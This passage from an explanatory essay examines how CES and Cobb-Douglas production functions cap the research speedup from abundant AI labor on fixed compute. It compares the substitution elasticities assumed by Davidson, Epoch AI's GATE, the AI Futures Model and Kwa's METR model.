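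Multiplying these corrections together shows roughly how much of the mismatch they explain. With $4.5 billion of compute, OpenAI's spending ratio is 0.16. Adding equity multiplies the ratio by 2.5, and adding the example's onboarding cost multiplies it by another 1.33. The ratio is then 0.52, which gives a labor weight of 0.34. If chips are also worth twice their price, the weight drops to 0.21. Both weights are far below the 0.71 that the commenter's guesses imply, although starting from the narrow compute figure of $1 billion would give 0.70 and 0.54. The main uncertainty is therefore how much of OpenAI's training budget paid for experiments. The broader figures seem closer to the truth because final runs account for so little of that budget.

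### Spending as evidence of beliefs

Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company's spending shares are evidence of what it believes each input adds, even when it does not choose the cheapest mix of inputs. OpenAI's managers seem to have believed in 2024 that 1 percent more compute would help research more than 1 percent more labor. This inference holds even when labor costs include equity, as long as experiment compute cost at least $2 billion.

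Research managers' beliefs about marginal returns are some evidence of the actual returns, because managers regularly see what happens when a team gets more chips or another engineer. But they rarely see the same project run once with more chips and once with another engineer. Companies may also copy one another's budgets, so similar shares at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai are weaker evidence than three independent judgments would be.

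Shortages also limit what an outsider can infer from spending shares. If a company can hire freely but cannot get enough chips, labor's share of its spending is an upper limit on the weight the company believes labor should have, since it would have spent more on compute if it could. If chips are plentiful but the company cannot absorb new staff quickly enough, the share is a lower limit. The leading companies have probably faced both constraints at once, so their labor shares could be too high or too low even as a measure of what they believe.

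## How a CES index limits the gain from adding labor

Because spending shares describe only the current mix of inputs, modelers who want to predict the effect of much more labor on constant compute usually choose the CES index:

R = (γE^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The index raises each input to the power ρ, takes a weighted average, and raises that average to the power 1/ρ. The substitution parameter ρ can take any value up to 1. Returns to scale are constant, because doubling both inputs multiplies the weighted average by 2^ρ and therefore doubles the index, R.

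The link between ρ and the elasticity of substitution, σ, comes from the same cost-minimization condition that makes cost shares equal elasticities. For a CES index, with w and p again the prices of labor and compute, the condition is

((1−γ)/γ) · (E/L)^(1−ρ) = w/p

If wages rise by 1 percent relative to compute, compute per researcher has to rise by 1/(1−ρ) percent to restore the equality. That percentage is the elasticity of substitution, so

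σ = 1/(1−ρ) and ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Whitfill and Wu write the index with (σ−1)/σ in place of ρ, which is the same formula.

### From fixed proportions to perfect substitutes

| ρ | σ | Index | Effect of unlimited labor on constant compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 0 | The smaller of E and L | No gain once L exceeds E |
| Below 0 | Between 0 and 1 | CES with complements | R approaches a ceiling |
| 0 | 1 | E^γ · L^(1−γ) | R has no ceiling but grows more slowly than L |
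| Between 0 and 1 | Above 1 | CES with substitutes | R has no ceiling and eventually grows in proportion to L |
| 1 | ∞ | γE + (1−γ)L | Every unit of labor adds the same amount |

When ρ is very negative, the scarcer input dominates the average. If E is 2, L is 3 and ρ is −50, then E^ρ is more than 600 million times L^ρ. With equal weights, R is 2.03, and R would hardly change if L were 3,000. As ρ approaches negative infinity, the inputs become useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

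The formula is undefined at ρ = 0 because it divides by zero, but it approaches Cobb-Douglas as ρ approaches zero. For small ρ, E^ρ is approximately 1 + ρ·ln E and L^ρ is approximately 1 + ρ·ln L, so the logarithm of the bracket is approximately ρ·(γ·ln E + (1−γ)·ln L). Dividing by ρ leaves the logarithm of a Cobb-Douglas index.

At ρ = 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes, and a lab would buy only the one that adds more to R per dollar. Any positive ρ implies that research could go on without experiments. With ρ at 0.5 and equal weights, a lab with no experiment compute would have an R equal to a quarter of its labor. If ρ is zero or negative, R is zero without compute. A positive ρ may therefore describe research well near the current mix of inputs but be wrong about extreme mixes.

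### Confusing σ with ρ

People in this debate have sometimes confused σ with ρ, which can reverse a conclusion. The best-known case involves a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the long-run elasticity between capital and labor in the American economy. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) derived this range from 2,419 estimates in 77 studies. When the range came up in an online discussion of AI progress, one participant had to clarify that it referred to σ.

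A σ of 0.45 to 0.87 converts to a ρ of −1.22 to −0.15, so capital and labor are complements. Misreading 0.45 to 0.87 as values of ρ would give a σ of 1.8 to 7.7, making them strong substitutes. In an AI model, that mistake would remove the ceiling on what labor can add.

Academic papers contain similar mistakes. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) calls ρ the elasticity of substitution and describes human and AI labor as strict complements when ρ approaches 0. Inputs are strict complements when σ approaches 0, but in the paper's own formula a ρ of 0 is the Cobb-Douglas case. *Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation* (2016) uses the opposite sign convention. It defines σ as 1/(1+ρ), so complements have a positive ρ, and its 0.4 corresponds to −0.4 here. A forum comment on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* leaves out a minus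 sign, giving ρ as about 0.4 in an argument that works only with −0.4.

### The ceiling

Let both inputs equal 1 at the start, so that R is also 1. With compute constant, the index becomes

R = (γ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows. At ρ = −1, for example, a hundred times the labor makes L^ρ one hundredth. The labor term eventually disappears and R approaches

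R_max = γ^(1/ρ)

With experiment compute E fixed, adding labor cannot raise R above γ^(1/ρ)·E. When γ is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2, γ^(1/ρ) is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so labor alone cannot raise R beyond 32 times its starting level. Doubling experiment compute doubles this ceiling.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculated the ceiling with equal weights. The table below repeats that calculation and adds two other published compute weights: 0.4, based on Greenblatt's estimates, and 2/3, which Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI.

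| ρ | σ | Ceiling at γ = 0.4 | Ceiling at γ = 0.5 | Ceiling at γ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 6.3 | 4 | 2.3 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 98 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 450 | 102 | 15 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 9,500 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | None | None | None |

The compute weight γ matters about as much as ρ. The logarithm of the ceiling is ln(1/γ)/|ρ|, so the ceiling falls when γ rises or ρ becomes more negative. Raising γ from 0.5 to 2/3 has the same effect as lowering ρ from −0.2 to −0.34. Davidson treats the weight as the less important parameter and keeps it at 0.5 throughout, but OpenAI's 2024 spending implies compute weights of 0.59 to 0.88. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 14 for a weight of 0.59 and 1.9 for a weight of 0.88.

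Small differences in σ also have large effects when σ is close to 1. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, by Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, collects 3,186 estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor, which average 0.9. Correcting for publication bias and two methodological problems lowers the figure to 0.3. With equal weights, the ceiling on the gain from adding labor is a factor of 512 when σ is 0.9 and 1.35 when σ is 0.3.

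Economists can hardly tell high ceilings apart using data from ordinary conditions. Davidson notes that they often estimate ρ where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold. With equal weights, doubling labor multiplies R by 1.41 if ρ is 0, by 1.41 if it is −0.1 and by 1.40 if it is −0.2. An economist would need extremely precise data to tell these cases apart, yet adding labor can raise R without limit in the first case, by a factor of at most 1,024 in the second and by at most 32 in the third. The ceiling also depends on σ staying constant while labor grows by many orders of magnitude, and Davidson points out that nobody has tested the CES formula over such a range.

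A high ceiling may also have little practical effect. At ρ = −0.2 with equal weights, reaching half of the ceiling takes about 14,000 times the starting labor.

### Choosing a starting point

The calculation of the ceiling set both inputs to 1 at the start. Economists call this normalization, and it gives γ a meaning that doesn't depend on units. Embrey (2019), in *On the Benefits of Normalization in Production Functions*, shows that without it the weight in a CES formula changes with the units of measurement. In the example, a goldsmith spends as much on gold as on skilled labor and uses 100 grams of gold per month of work. If ρ is −1, the weight on gold is 100/101 when gold is measured in grams and 1/10,001 when it is measured in tonnes, even though gold's share of spending is one half in both cases.

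To normalize the index, a modeler divides each input by its value at a chosen date, here written E₀ and L₀:

R/R₀ = (γ(E/E₀)^ρ + (1−γ)(L/L₀)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

At that date, γ is compute's output elasticity, which equals its share of spending if the lab minimizes costs. Davidson does this implicitly by starting from equal inputs. Skipping this step can cause large errors. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and 5,000 chips, spends as much in total on researchers as on chips, and has a ρ of −0.2. A modeler who knows that compute's share of spending is one half sets γ to 0.5.

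| Values entered for compute and labor | Compute share implied at the start | Maximum gain in R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (normalized) | 50% | 32-fold |
| 5,000 chips and 100 researchers | 31% | 330-fold |
| 43.8 million chip-hours and 100 researchers | 7% | 630,000-fold |

Only the first row describes the lab correctly. The maximum gain is always S_E^(1/ρ), where S_E is compute's share at the starting point. Units therefore make no difference once a modeler has matched the formula to the right share. This problem doesn't arise with Cobb-Douglas, because changing units only multiplies R by a constant.

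Away from the starting point, γ is no longer compute's share. If compute stays constant and labor grows to L times its starting value, labor's share is

S_L = (1−γ)L^ρ / (γ + (1−γ)L^ρ)

With equal weights and ρ at −0.2, labor's share falls from 50 percent to 33 percent after 32-fold growth in labor, 20 percent after 1,000-fold growth and 11 percent after 33,000-fold growth. At that point, one percent more labor adds only 0.11 percent to R, compared with 0.5 percent under Cobb-Douglas.

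A modeler can choose any date as the starting point, but γ has to equal compute's share on that date. After the 32-fold growth in labor, R has risen 4.2-fold and compute's share is 2/3. Restarting from there with γ at 2/3 gives a maximum further gain of 7.6-fold, which multiplied by 4.2 gives the original 32-fold limit on R. Keeping γ at 0.5 would wrongly allow another 32-fold gain.

### Temporary acceleration below the ceiling

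A ceiling on R does not by itself determine whether AI progress accelerates. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* points out that a CES formula describes how inputs combine at one time, while acceleration depends on how discoveries affect later research. Modeling acceleration therefore requires putting the index into the idea-production equation, dA/dt = θ · A^φ · R^λ.

Once R is close to its ceiling, only A^φ can still grow. Whitfill and Wu show that with σ below 1, explosive growth with constant compute requires φ above 1. They find this implausible because a constant human staff could then produce an explosion without any automation.

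Progress can still accelerate for a while. If AI systems do all research labor and the stock of chips is constant, progress accelerates as long as φ + λ·S_L exceeds 1. With φ at 0.7, λ at 0.8 and equal weights, the sum starts at 1.1. It falls as labor's share, S_L, shrinks, and reaches 1 when that share is 37.5 percent. This happens after labor and A have grown 13-fold if ρ is −0.2, or 3.6-fold if ρ is −0.4. The growth rate of A declines from then on. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt and think elasticities are likely to change.

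The parallelization penalty λ also lowers the maximum speed of progress. Davidson applies the CES formula directly to the pace of progress, which amounts to setting λ to 1. If λ is 0.8 and R can rise at most 32-fold, speed can rise at most 16-fold at a given level of A.

### Does the formula assume that today is special?

In the forum discussion of Davidson's essay, Greenblatt objected that the calculation assumes neither labor nor compute is already a bottleneck. That would be a remarkable coincidence, since compute has grown much faster than labor.

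Two imaginary worlds illustrate the objection. In one, AI companies have their current chips, but the only AI researcher is Bob, who is as capable as the median employee at an AI company and thinks ten times more slowly. Using a ρ of −0.4 and equal weights, someone in that world could conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about sixfold. Yet real AI companies already make progress far more than six times as fast as Bob would. In the other world, companies have their current staff, but their only computer is a person with an abacus. Because the CES formula treats its inputs symmetrically, the same reasoning would imply that modern chips could speed up progress only about sixfold.

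Davidson replied that nobody in either world could make this argument, because one input would obviously be the bottleneck. Bob could not use the chips he already had, so a company would pay almost nothing for more. With only an abacus, another researcher would be worth almost nothing. In the real world, companies pay very high salaries for top researchers, and researchers ask for more compute, so both inputs must still be valuable. Davidson therefore chose equal weights, though he expected them to be only roughly right.

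The formula supports this reply once the weights are adjusted. Suppose a lab with 4,000 researchers has equal shares today and a ρ of −0.4. Replacing its staff with Bob lowers compute's share to 1.4 percent, and the maximum gain from adding labor from there is about 41,000-fold. Going from Bob to the current staff gives a 7,300-fold gain, and adding labor beyond that can multiply it by at most 5.7, which is the ceiling the lab faces today. The absurd result came from using a weight of 0.5 when compute's share would be tiny.

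Greenblatt's historical evidence is harder to answer. The compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom. Greenblatt estimates that frontier labor has grown by only three or four orders of magnitude, and by perhaps two after adjusting for quality and the parallelization penalty. If labor grew by three and a half orders of magnitude, compute per researcher rose about 30,000-fold.

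If labor and compute are strong complements, a change that large should have made one of them a severe bottleneck. If labor's share is 50 percent today and ρ is −0.4, its share was 1.6 percent in 2012, and doubling the number of researchers then would have raised R by only 1 percent. If the shares were equal in 2012 instead, doubling compute today would raise R by only 1 percent. Greenblatt doubts that labor was close to useless in 2012, and companies' spending on chips suggests that compute is far from useless now. The problem is milder when ρ is closer to zero. A 50 percent labor share today implies a share of 11 percent in 2012 if ρ is −0.2, and 26 percent if ρ is −0.1.

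Greenblatt also argued that if labor and compute were complements, compute's share of spending would fall as chips became cheaper, but at AI companies it seems to have risen. Another participant replied that compute has become much cheaper relative to labor, so companies would have bought more of it per researcher even if the two were complements. But at a ρ of −0.4, a 30,000-fold rise in compute per researcher requires a two-million-fold fall in the price of compute relative to labor. Much of the rise came from companies spending far more on chips.

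Davidson found the historical argument against a CES index of labor and raw compute compelling, and took it as further reason to put ρ above −0.2. Davidson thinks the argument is weaker if the second input is the number of frontier-scale experiments, which has changed much less than raw compute.

Greenblatt then described an AI company with OpenAI's resources, staffed by aliens. They think ten times more slowly than people, and the best of them is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If this company would progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI, a company with equally large advantages over OpenAI should perhaps progress ten times faster. Davidson thought this was probably the strongest argument against the frontier-experiment version too. That version implies that extra compute wouldn't help the aliens, but they could use it to search automatically for better designs or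 run all their experiments at a larger scale.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, compares three companies with the same total compute. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and engineers working for a year. SlowCorp has 800, none above the current median, working for a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000, all as good as the best people today, working for the equivalent of 50 years. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of the time. AutomatedCorp should then be at least about ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times.

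This inference depends on losses and gains being roughly symmetrical, which they are under Cobb-Douglas but not when the inputs are complements. With equal shares today and a ρ of −0.4, cutting labor by a factor of 32 reduces R tenfold, but multiplying it by 32 raises R only 3.2-fold. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge this possibility with the example of growing wheat on a fixed area of land, where a hundred times less water would ruin the crop but a hundred times more would barely help. They doubt that the asymmetry makes a big difference in AI research, again because compute has grown by so many orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard limit.

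In the forum discussion, Greenblatt suggested that the gain from adding labor might still have a ceiling under an asymmetrical formula, in which compute can be a bottleneck but, over a wide range, labor cannot. More compute would always speed up research, while more labor could multiply that speed only up to a limit that hardly depends on the amount of compute. Such a formula would fit the history better than a CES index with strong complements. It also implies that if a lab kept increasing labor and compute in proportion, extra labor would eventually add nothing. Greenblatt finds this somewhat hard to believe, but Davidson doesn't, since there may be a point beyond which nobody can improve an experiment's design or learn anything from a smaller experiment.

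General comparisons with other industries have not settled whether the returns to labor flatten just above today's level. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that hypothetical aliens with a different level of research labor could use the same comparisons to predict a limit just above their own level. Evidence for a limit near ours would have to come from a detailed understanding of how AI research works or, more reliably, from experiments that vary the amount of labor.

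## The substitution elasticities that AI progress models assume

Anyone who uses a CES index for research input has to choose a value of ρ. Most forecasters had little or no data from AI research when they chose theirs, so they relied on estimates from other industries or on guesses about how much unlimited labor would help.

The elasticities that AI progress models assume are hard to compare because they don't all describe substitution between the same inputs. Some describe substitution between research labor and experiment compute, and determine how much extra labor helps when the stock of chips is constant. Others describe substitution between research tasks, such as coding and planning experiments, and determine how much automating some tasks helps while people still do the rest. For example, a July 2026 note by METR combines coding and non-coding work in a Cobb-Douglas formula, weighting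 coding by its share of researchers' time, and also tries a CES version. If coding takes 40 percent of researchers' time and AI increases the amount of code tenfold, the Cobb-Douglas version gives 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times the research output. The formula doesn't include experiment compute, so an elasticity from such a model can't be used to calculate how much a fixed supply of compute limits research output.

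### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

The oldest of these models is Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023. At its core, according to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, are three CES functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labor, effective compute (the amount of computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) and a level of automation. The functions are task-based, which in outline means

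R = (Σ wᵢ · xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where xᵢ is the work done on task i and wᵢ is the task's weight. AI systems take over more tasks as they improve, and the tasks they cannot do become the bottleneck. Davidson counts two kinds of task among these bottlenecks: those that still need people, and those that need equipment, such as experiments. The model therefore uses CES functions for substitution between tasks as well as between labor and physical inputs.

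Davidson chose values of ρ that make physical inputs limit the economy much more than they limit research. The choice was based on a thought experiment in which the smartest human minds are uploaded to computers and billions of copies run at 100 times normal speed. Davidson expected the copies to speed up research a great deal, but to add much less to the supply of goods and services if technology did not improve. In Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, unlimited cognitive labor raises GDP only about fourfold when physical capital and technology stay constant. With equal weights on labor and capital, a fourfold ceiling corresponds to a ρ of −0.5, or a σ of 0.67. This value applies to the whole economy and is not Davidson's estimate for AI research.

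### GATE and total research spending

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth, needs no elasticity between research labor and experiment compute. Its only input to software research is total investment, I. In the notation used here, its equation is

(dA/dt)/A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Epoch AI chose total investment to keep the model simple. If prices and returns to scale are constant and labs always buy the cheapest mix of inputs, doubling the budget doubles R at any value of σ. The simplification fails when AI makes research labor cheaper. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, halving the price of labor would raise R by 41 percent on the same budget, but in GATE's equation R would stay the same unless the budget grew.

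GATE lets users vary how strongly tasks complement one another, but these are tasks in the wider economy. Automating them raises output, which pays for more research. The forum post *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes both GATE and Davidson's model as dividing AI research into tasks and using experiment compute as an input, but that description does not match GATE's equation for software.

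### The argument from manufacturing

Epoch AI's best-known argument about σ comes from a blog post that Davidson quotes in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. The post combines labor and experiment compute in a CES index. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, but pointed out that inputs are often complements elsewhere in the economy. It cited Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate that σ between labor and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. Epoch AI argued that complementarity this strong would end a software-driven acceleration before algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold.

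Davidson was unsure how Epoch AI had reached the tenfold figure, and reconstructed the argument from the ceiling, which is about sixfold with equal weights. The condition for acceleration gives a more direct check. When AI systems do all the research labor on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates only while labor's share is above β/λ. With equal weights at the start and a σ of 0.7, labor's share falls to 27 percent by the time labor and algorithmic efficiency have grown tenfold. Progress would still be accelerating then only if the returns to research, λ/β, were above 3.7, and Ho and Whitfill estimated 0.96 for OpenAI. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore follows from its elasticity. The weak point is that this value comes from factories and may not apply to AI research.

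### Davidson's case for values nearer zero

In a 2025 essay, Davidson argues that AI research depends less on its physical input than manufacturing does, and he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, or σ between 0.83 and 1. An earlier report he co-wrote assumed a ρ of exactly 0, which he calls probably a bit too high in the essay. Like Epoch AI's value, these describe substitution between labor and compute.

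Some of Davidson's reasons concern the economic estimates, which are hard to get right and mostly measure how output responds to a change in inputs over a short period. Estimates over longer periods tend to find more substitution. Davidson cites a hypothesis by Jones (2003) that a sudden influx of workers is of limited use at first because they lack equipment, but that firms eventually invent production methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Factories might take decades to do this, but Davidson suggests that millions of fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganize AI research in days or weeks, so the long-run elasticity would apply almost immediately.

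A skeptic can answer that testing whether a reorganized research process works still takes compute, and that thinking faster doesn't shorten a training run. Davidson also mentions, as a toy example, that an unlimited number of AI researchers could replace experiments by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, but acknowledges that this isn't feasible in practice. It would also use far more compute than running the experiments, since the AI researchers themselves run on chips.

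The economic estimates also describe the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers who guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was a factor of six, which exceeds the 5.7-fold ceiling on what unlimited labor could add at a ρ of −0.4 with equal weights. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but anyone who accepts them has to reject either that ρ or the assumption that better researchers are equivalent to more researchers.

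Davidson gives more importance to the size of the ceiling. After asking AI researchers what they could do with abundant labor, Davidson considers a maximum speedup below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. With equal weights, this makes values of ρ below about −0.3 implausible and values below about −0.2 somewhat implausible. With abundant labor, a lab could run smaller experiments, design better ones, stop unpromising ones early and optimize every part of its software. A washing machine factory has no obvious equivalent of a smaller experiment, and would gain much less from optimizing its operations. But Davidson derives the range for ρ from a guess about the ceiling, so the range isn't independent evidence that the ceiling is high. Davidson notes that a skeptic could accept a low maximum speed, and thinks that position is worth exploring.

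Davidson ranks highest because there may be several routes to better AI. A CES index with complements is limited by its scarcer input, but a lab needs only one route that works. It might extrapolate from small experiments, build better software around existing models, or use AI systems to generate training data. Each route has its own ρ, and labs would choose the route that makes the best use of abundant labor.

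To see how this raises substitution, suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and two research methods. The standard method produces one unit of R from one researcher and 10 units of compute. The frugal method produces 0.3 units of R from one researcher and 1 unit of compute. With 10 researchers, the standard method is better, and R is 10. With 100 researchers, the lab switches to the frugal method, and R is 30. Ten times the labor has tripled R, even though neither method allows any substitution by itself. Adding more than 100 researchers would not increase R further. Having multiple methods raises the limit on R, but removes it only if there is always another method that needs less compute per unit of R.

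Davidson's essay also describes skeptics' further argument that even if abundant labor made every experiment as informative as possible, new ideas would keep getting harder to find and would require more experiments. Progress on constant chips would therefore slow after an initial jump. In the forum discussion, Davidson considered another limit, which is that some experiments have to run one after another, however many chips are available. Davidson thought this limit was real to some extent but rejected the strong version, because it would imply that expanding research in other sciences eventually becomes pointless, which has never happened. Davidson also objected that better algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips, which changes what should count as the compute input.

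Davidson concludes that compute is unlikely to block an acceleration early on, because values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude. This overstates how long the results stay similar. With equal weights, 1,000 times the labor raises R 32-fold if ρ is 0 and 10-fold if it is −0.2, a threefold difference after only three orders of magnitude. Davidson's overall estimate is cautious, with a 10 to 40 percent chance that software progress could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

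### The AI Futures Model

The forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027* published a more detailed model in December 2025. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), an elasticity between tasks and an elasticity between labor and compute appear in separate equations. The model starts with coding labor:

L = (∫₀¹ (Hᵢ + ηᵢ·Kᵢ)^(−2) di)^(−1/2)

Hᵢ is the human labor on coding task i, Kᵢ is the inference compute that runs AI coders on it, and ηᵢ is the labor that each unit of this compute supplies. ηᵢ is zero until AI can do the task, and then rises as AI improves. People and AI are perfect substitutes within a task, but the exponent of −2 makes different tasks strong complements (σ = 1/3). If AI supplies unlimited labor for half of the tasks and people divide their time among the rest, coding labor rises 2.8-fold.

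The next equation combines coding labor with experiment compute into what the model calls experiment throughput, X:

X = (γ·(E^0.65)^ρ + (1−γ)·(L^0.5)^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 are approximate default values for diminishing returns. They do the work of the parallelization penalty λ, so the model does not raise total research input to another power. Research input and progress are then

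R = T · X and dA/dt = A^(1−β) · R

T is research taste, the ability to choose research directions and experiments and to learn from the results.

The value of −0.155 corresponds to a σ of 0.87, but it is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's −0.4 or Davidson's −0.2, because the model raises both inputs to powers below 1 before combining them. The total exponent inside the bracket is −0.08 on coding labor (0.5 × −0.155) and −0.10 on compute (0.65 × −0.155). The σ between the raw quantities is therefore between 0.91 and 0.93, so labor and compute are weaker complements in the model than a σ of 0.87 would imply.

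Confusing the model's two substitution parameters would be a worse mistake. When γ is 0.63, a ρ of −0.155 limits the gain from unlimited coding labor to 20-fold. Using the task parameter, −2, instead would lower that limit to 1.26-fold.

### How the model gets its parameters

The forecasters estimated answers to hypothetical questions and chose values of γ, ρ and the exponents that reproduce those answers. Nobody measured these parameters in a lab. One question is how fast research would go with unlimited coding labor and today's compute, and the 90 percent interval for the answer runs from 2 to 201 times the current speed. Another is how much research would slow down with a tenth of the experiment compute.

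The link between answers and parameters is easiest to see at the extremes. If today's inputs both equal 1, unlimited coding labor multiplies throughput by M_L = γ^(1/ρ), and unlimited compute multiplies it by M_E = (1−γ)^(1/ρ). Since the weights add up to one,

M_L^ρ + M_E^ρ = 1

Two answers therefore determine ρ, and γ follows from either. For example, answers of 20 for unlimited labor (the geometric midpoint of the interval) and 600 for unlimited compute give a ρ of −0.155 and a γ of 0.63. The answer to the question about a tenth of the compute then determines the exponent on compute. A 2.7-fold slowdown implies an exponent of 0.65, and a 4.7-fold slowdown would imply 1, meaning no diminishing returns.

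If the lab in this illustration minimized its costs, compute would make up 69 percent of its combined spending on coders and experiments. That is close to Ho and Whitfill's compute weight of 2/3 for OpenAI, although their labor costs also include people who choose and interpret experiments.

The interval is so wide that it leaves the ceiling almost undetermined. If the answer for unlimited compute stays at 600, an answer of 2 for unlimited labor gives a ρ of −0.27, and an answer of 201 gives −0.12. These values of ρ look fairly similar, but the most that coding labor could achieve differs a hundredfold between them.

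The table below uses the illustrative parameters and holds experiment compute and research taste constant. The last column shows a Cobb-Douglas index with the same starting elasticities.

| Coding labor | Throughput in the AI Futures Model | Throughput under Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 100 times | 2.1-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 1,000 times | 2.9-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 1 million times | 6.1-fold | 13-fold |
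| Unlimited | 20-fold | No limit |

Multiplying coding labor by a million reaches less than a third of the ceiling. At realistic amounts of labor, most of the limitation comes from the exponent of 0.5 and the low weight on labor, not from ρ.

Kwa has questioned whether a CES formula is valid at such extremes, since the hypothetical questions concern human researchers. A superhuman AI researcher might need less compute for each experiment or coordinate well enough to reduce the penalty for working in parallel. Lifland, one of the model's developers, agreed that AI and human labor should ideally have different penalties. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that the model leaves out a shift toward research that needs less compute, the possibility Davidson considers most important.

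The AI Futures Project's earlier model for *AI 2027* had labor as the only input to software progress. In the group's published comparison, the median-parameter forecast for a superhuman coder moved about five years later, from January 2027 to December 2031, and adding experiment compute accounted for about one year of that delay.

### Research taste has no compute ceiling

Research taste, T, multiplies the output of the CES formula, so doubling T doubles research throughput, R, no matter how little compute a lab has. The model assumes that taste among human researchers follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and a 99.9th percentile of 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. With the illustrative parameters, raising a lab's average taste by a little over four standard deviations would increase throughput as much as multiplying its coding labor by a million.

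AI systems replace the researchers whose taste is worse than theirs. The lab's average taste rises slowly while the AI systems replace only the weakest researchers, and faster once everyone relies on their judgment. Taste then grows as effective compute to the power m, so a 1 percent rise in effective compute raises taste by about m percent. If chips and throughput stay constant, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, is proportional to A^(m−β). Growth accelerates if m is greater than β, a case the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity.

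This happens in 38 percent of its simulations. In the median case, each doubling of research speed from taste alone takes 20 percent longer than the one before, which implies that m is about four fifths of β. This condition does not depend on the elasticity between labor and compute. If the model had treated taste as a multiplier on labor inside the CES formula, compute would have limited its effect too, and a sustained acceleration with chips held constant would have required φ above 1, as Whitfill and Wu showed for CES indices with σ below 1. Placing taste outside the formula therefore matters more for a runaway than the choice of ρ.

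That placement is reasonable because taste determines how much a lab learns from each experiment, so it naturally multiplies the number of experiments. But a commenter on the model argued that researchers acquire taste by seeing the results of experiments, and that their taste loses value as the field moves on to new problems. If so, a lab that cannot run more experiments may also be unable to keep improving its taste, and compute would limit T indirectly. The assumed value of taste far beyond the human range is equally uncertain. If the human pattern continued, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median taste, but Kwa said he had no idea whether such a researcher would really find ideas that much better. The model caps taste, but the cap represents the limits of intelligence rather than a shortage of chips.

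The August 2026 revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), lists no change to the formula for labor and compute. It adds forecasts anchored to revenue and to how much AI speeds up coding. Lifland raised the estimate for top human taste from 3.7 to 4 and the rate at which AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3. The model now also simulates the training run of the leading AI system, because a lab has to train a new system before it benefits from better algorithms. Compute therefore constrains progress through training as well as through experiments, which makes the takeoff somewhat slower.

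### Kwa and Lifland on Cobb-Douglas

Kwa's forecasting model for METR simplifies the AI Futures Model and changes both of its elasticities. It combines labor and compute in a Cobb-Douglas index and assumes that research tasks cannot substitute for one another at all.

| Model | σ between labor and compute | σ between research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's argument from manufacturing | 0.7 | Not modeled |
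| *GATE* | Not needed | Not modeled |
| Davidson's 2025 essay | 0.83 to 1 | Not modeled |
| AI Futures Model | 0.87 (0.91 to 0.93 between raw inputs) | 0.33 |
| Kwa's model | 1 | 0 |

Kwa asked why the AI Futures Model did not simply use Cobb-Douglas, since the model's plausible range for ρ includes zero. Lifland objected that Cobb-Douglas allows unlimited progress from unlimited compute. Kwa replied that researchers with unlimited compute would reach superintelligence in days or weeks, which implies a speedup of 100 to 1,000 times up to that point. The ceiling of 600 in the illustration above lies within that range, so the two views need not conflict until after superintelligence arrives.

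Lifland's objection rules out a ρ of exactly zero, but not one close to zero. With the illustrative weights, a ρ of −0.05 would limit the gain from unlimited compute to about 400 million times. That would satisfy the objection, yet the formula would be almost indistinguishable from Cobb-Douglas at any realistic mix of inputs. The objection also concerns unlimited compute, while a software-driven runaway involves abundant labor and limited compute. A CES index uses the same ρ for both cases, so choosing a ρ that limits the gain from unlimited compute also limits the gain from unlimited labor.

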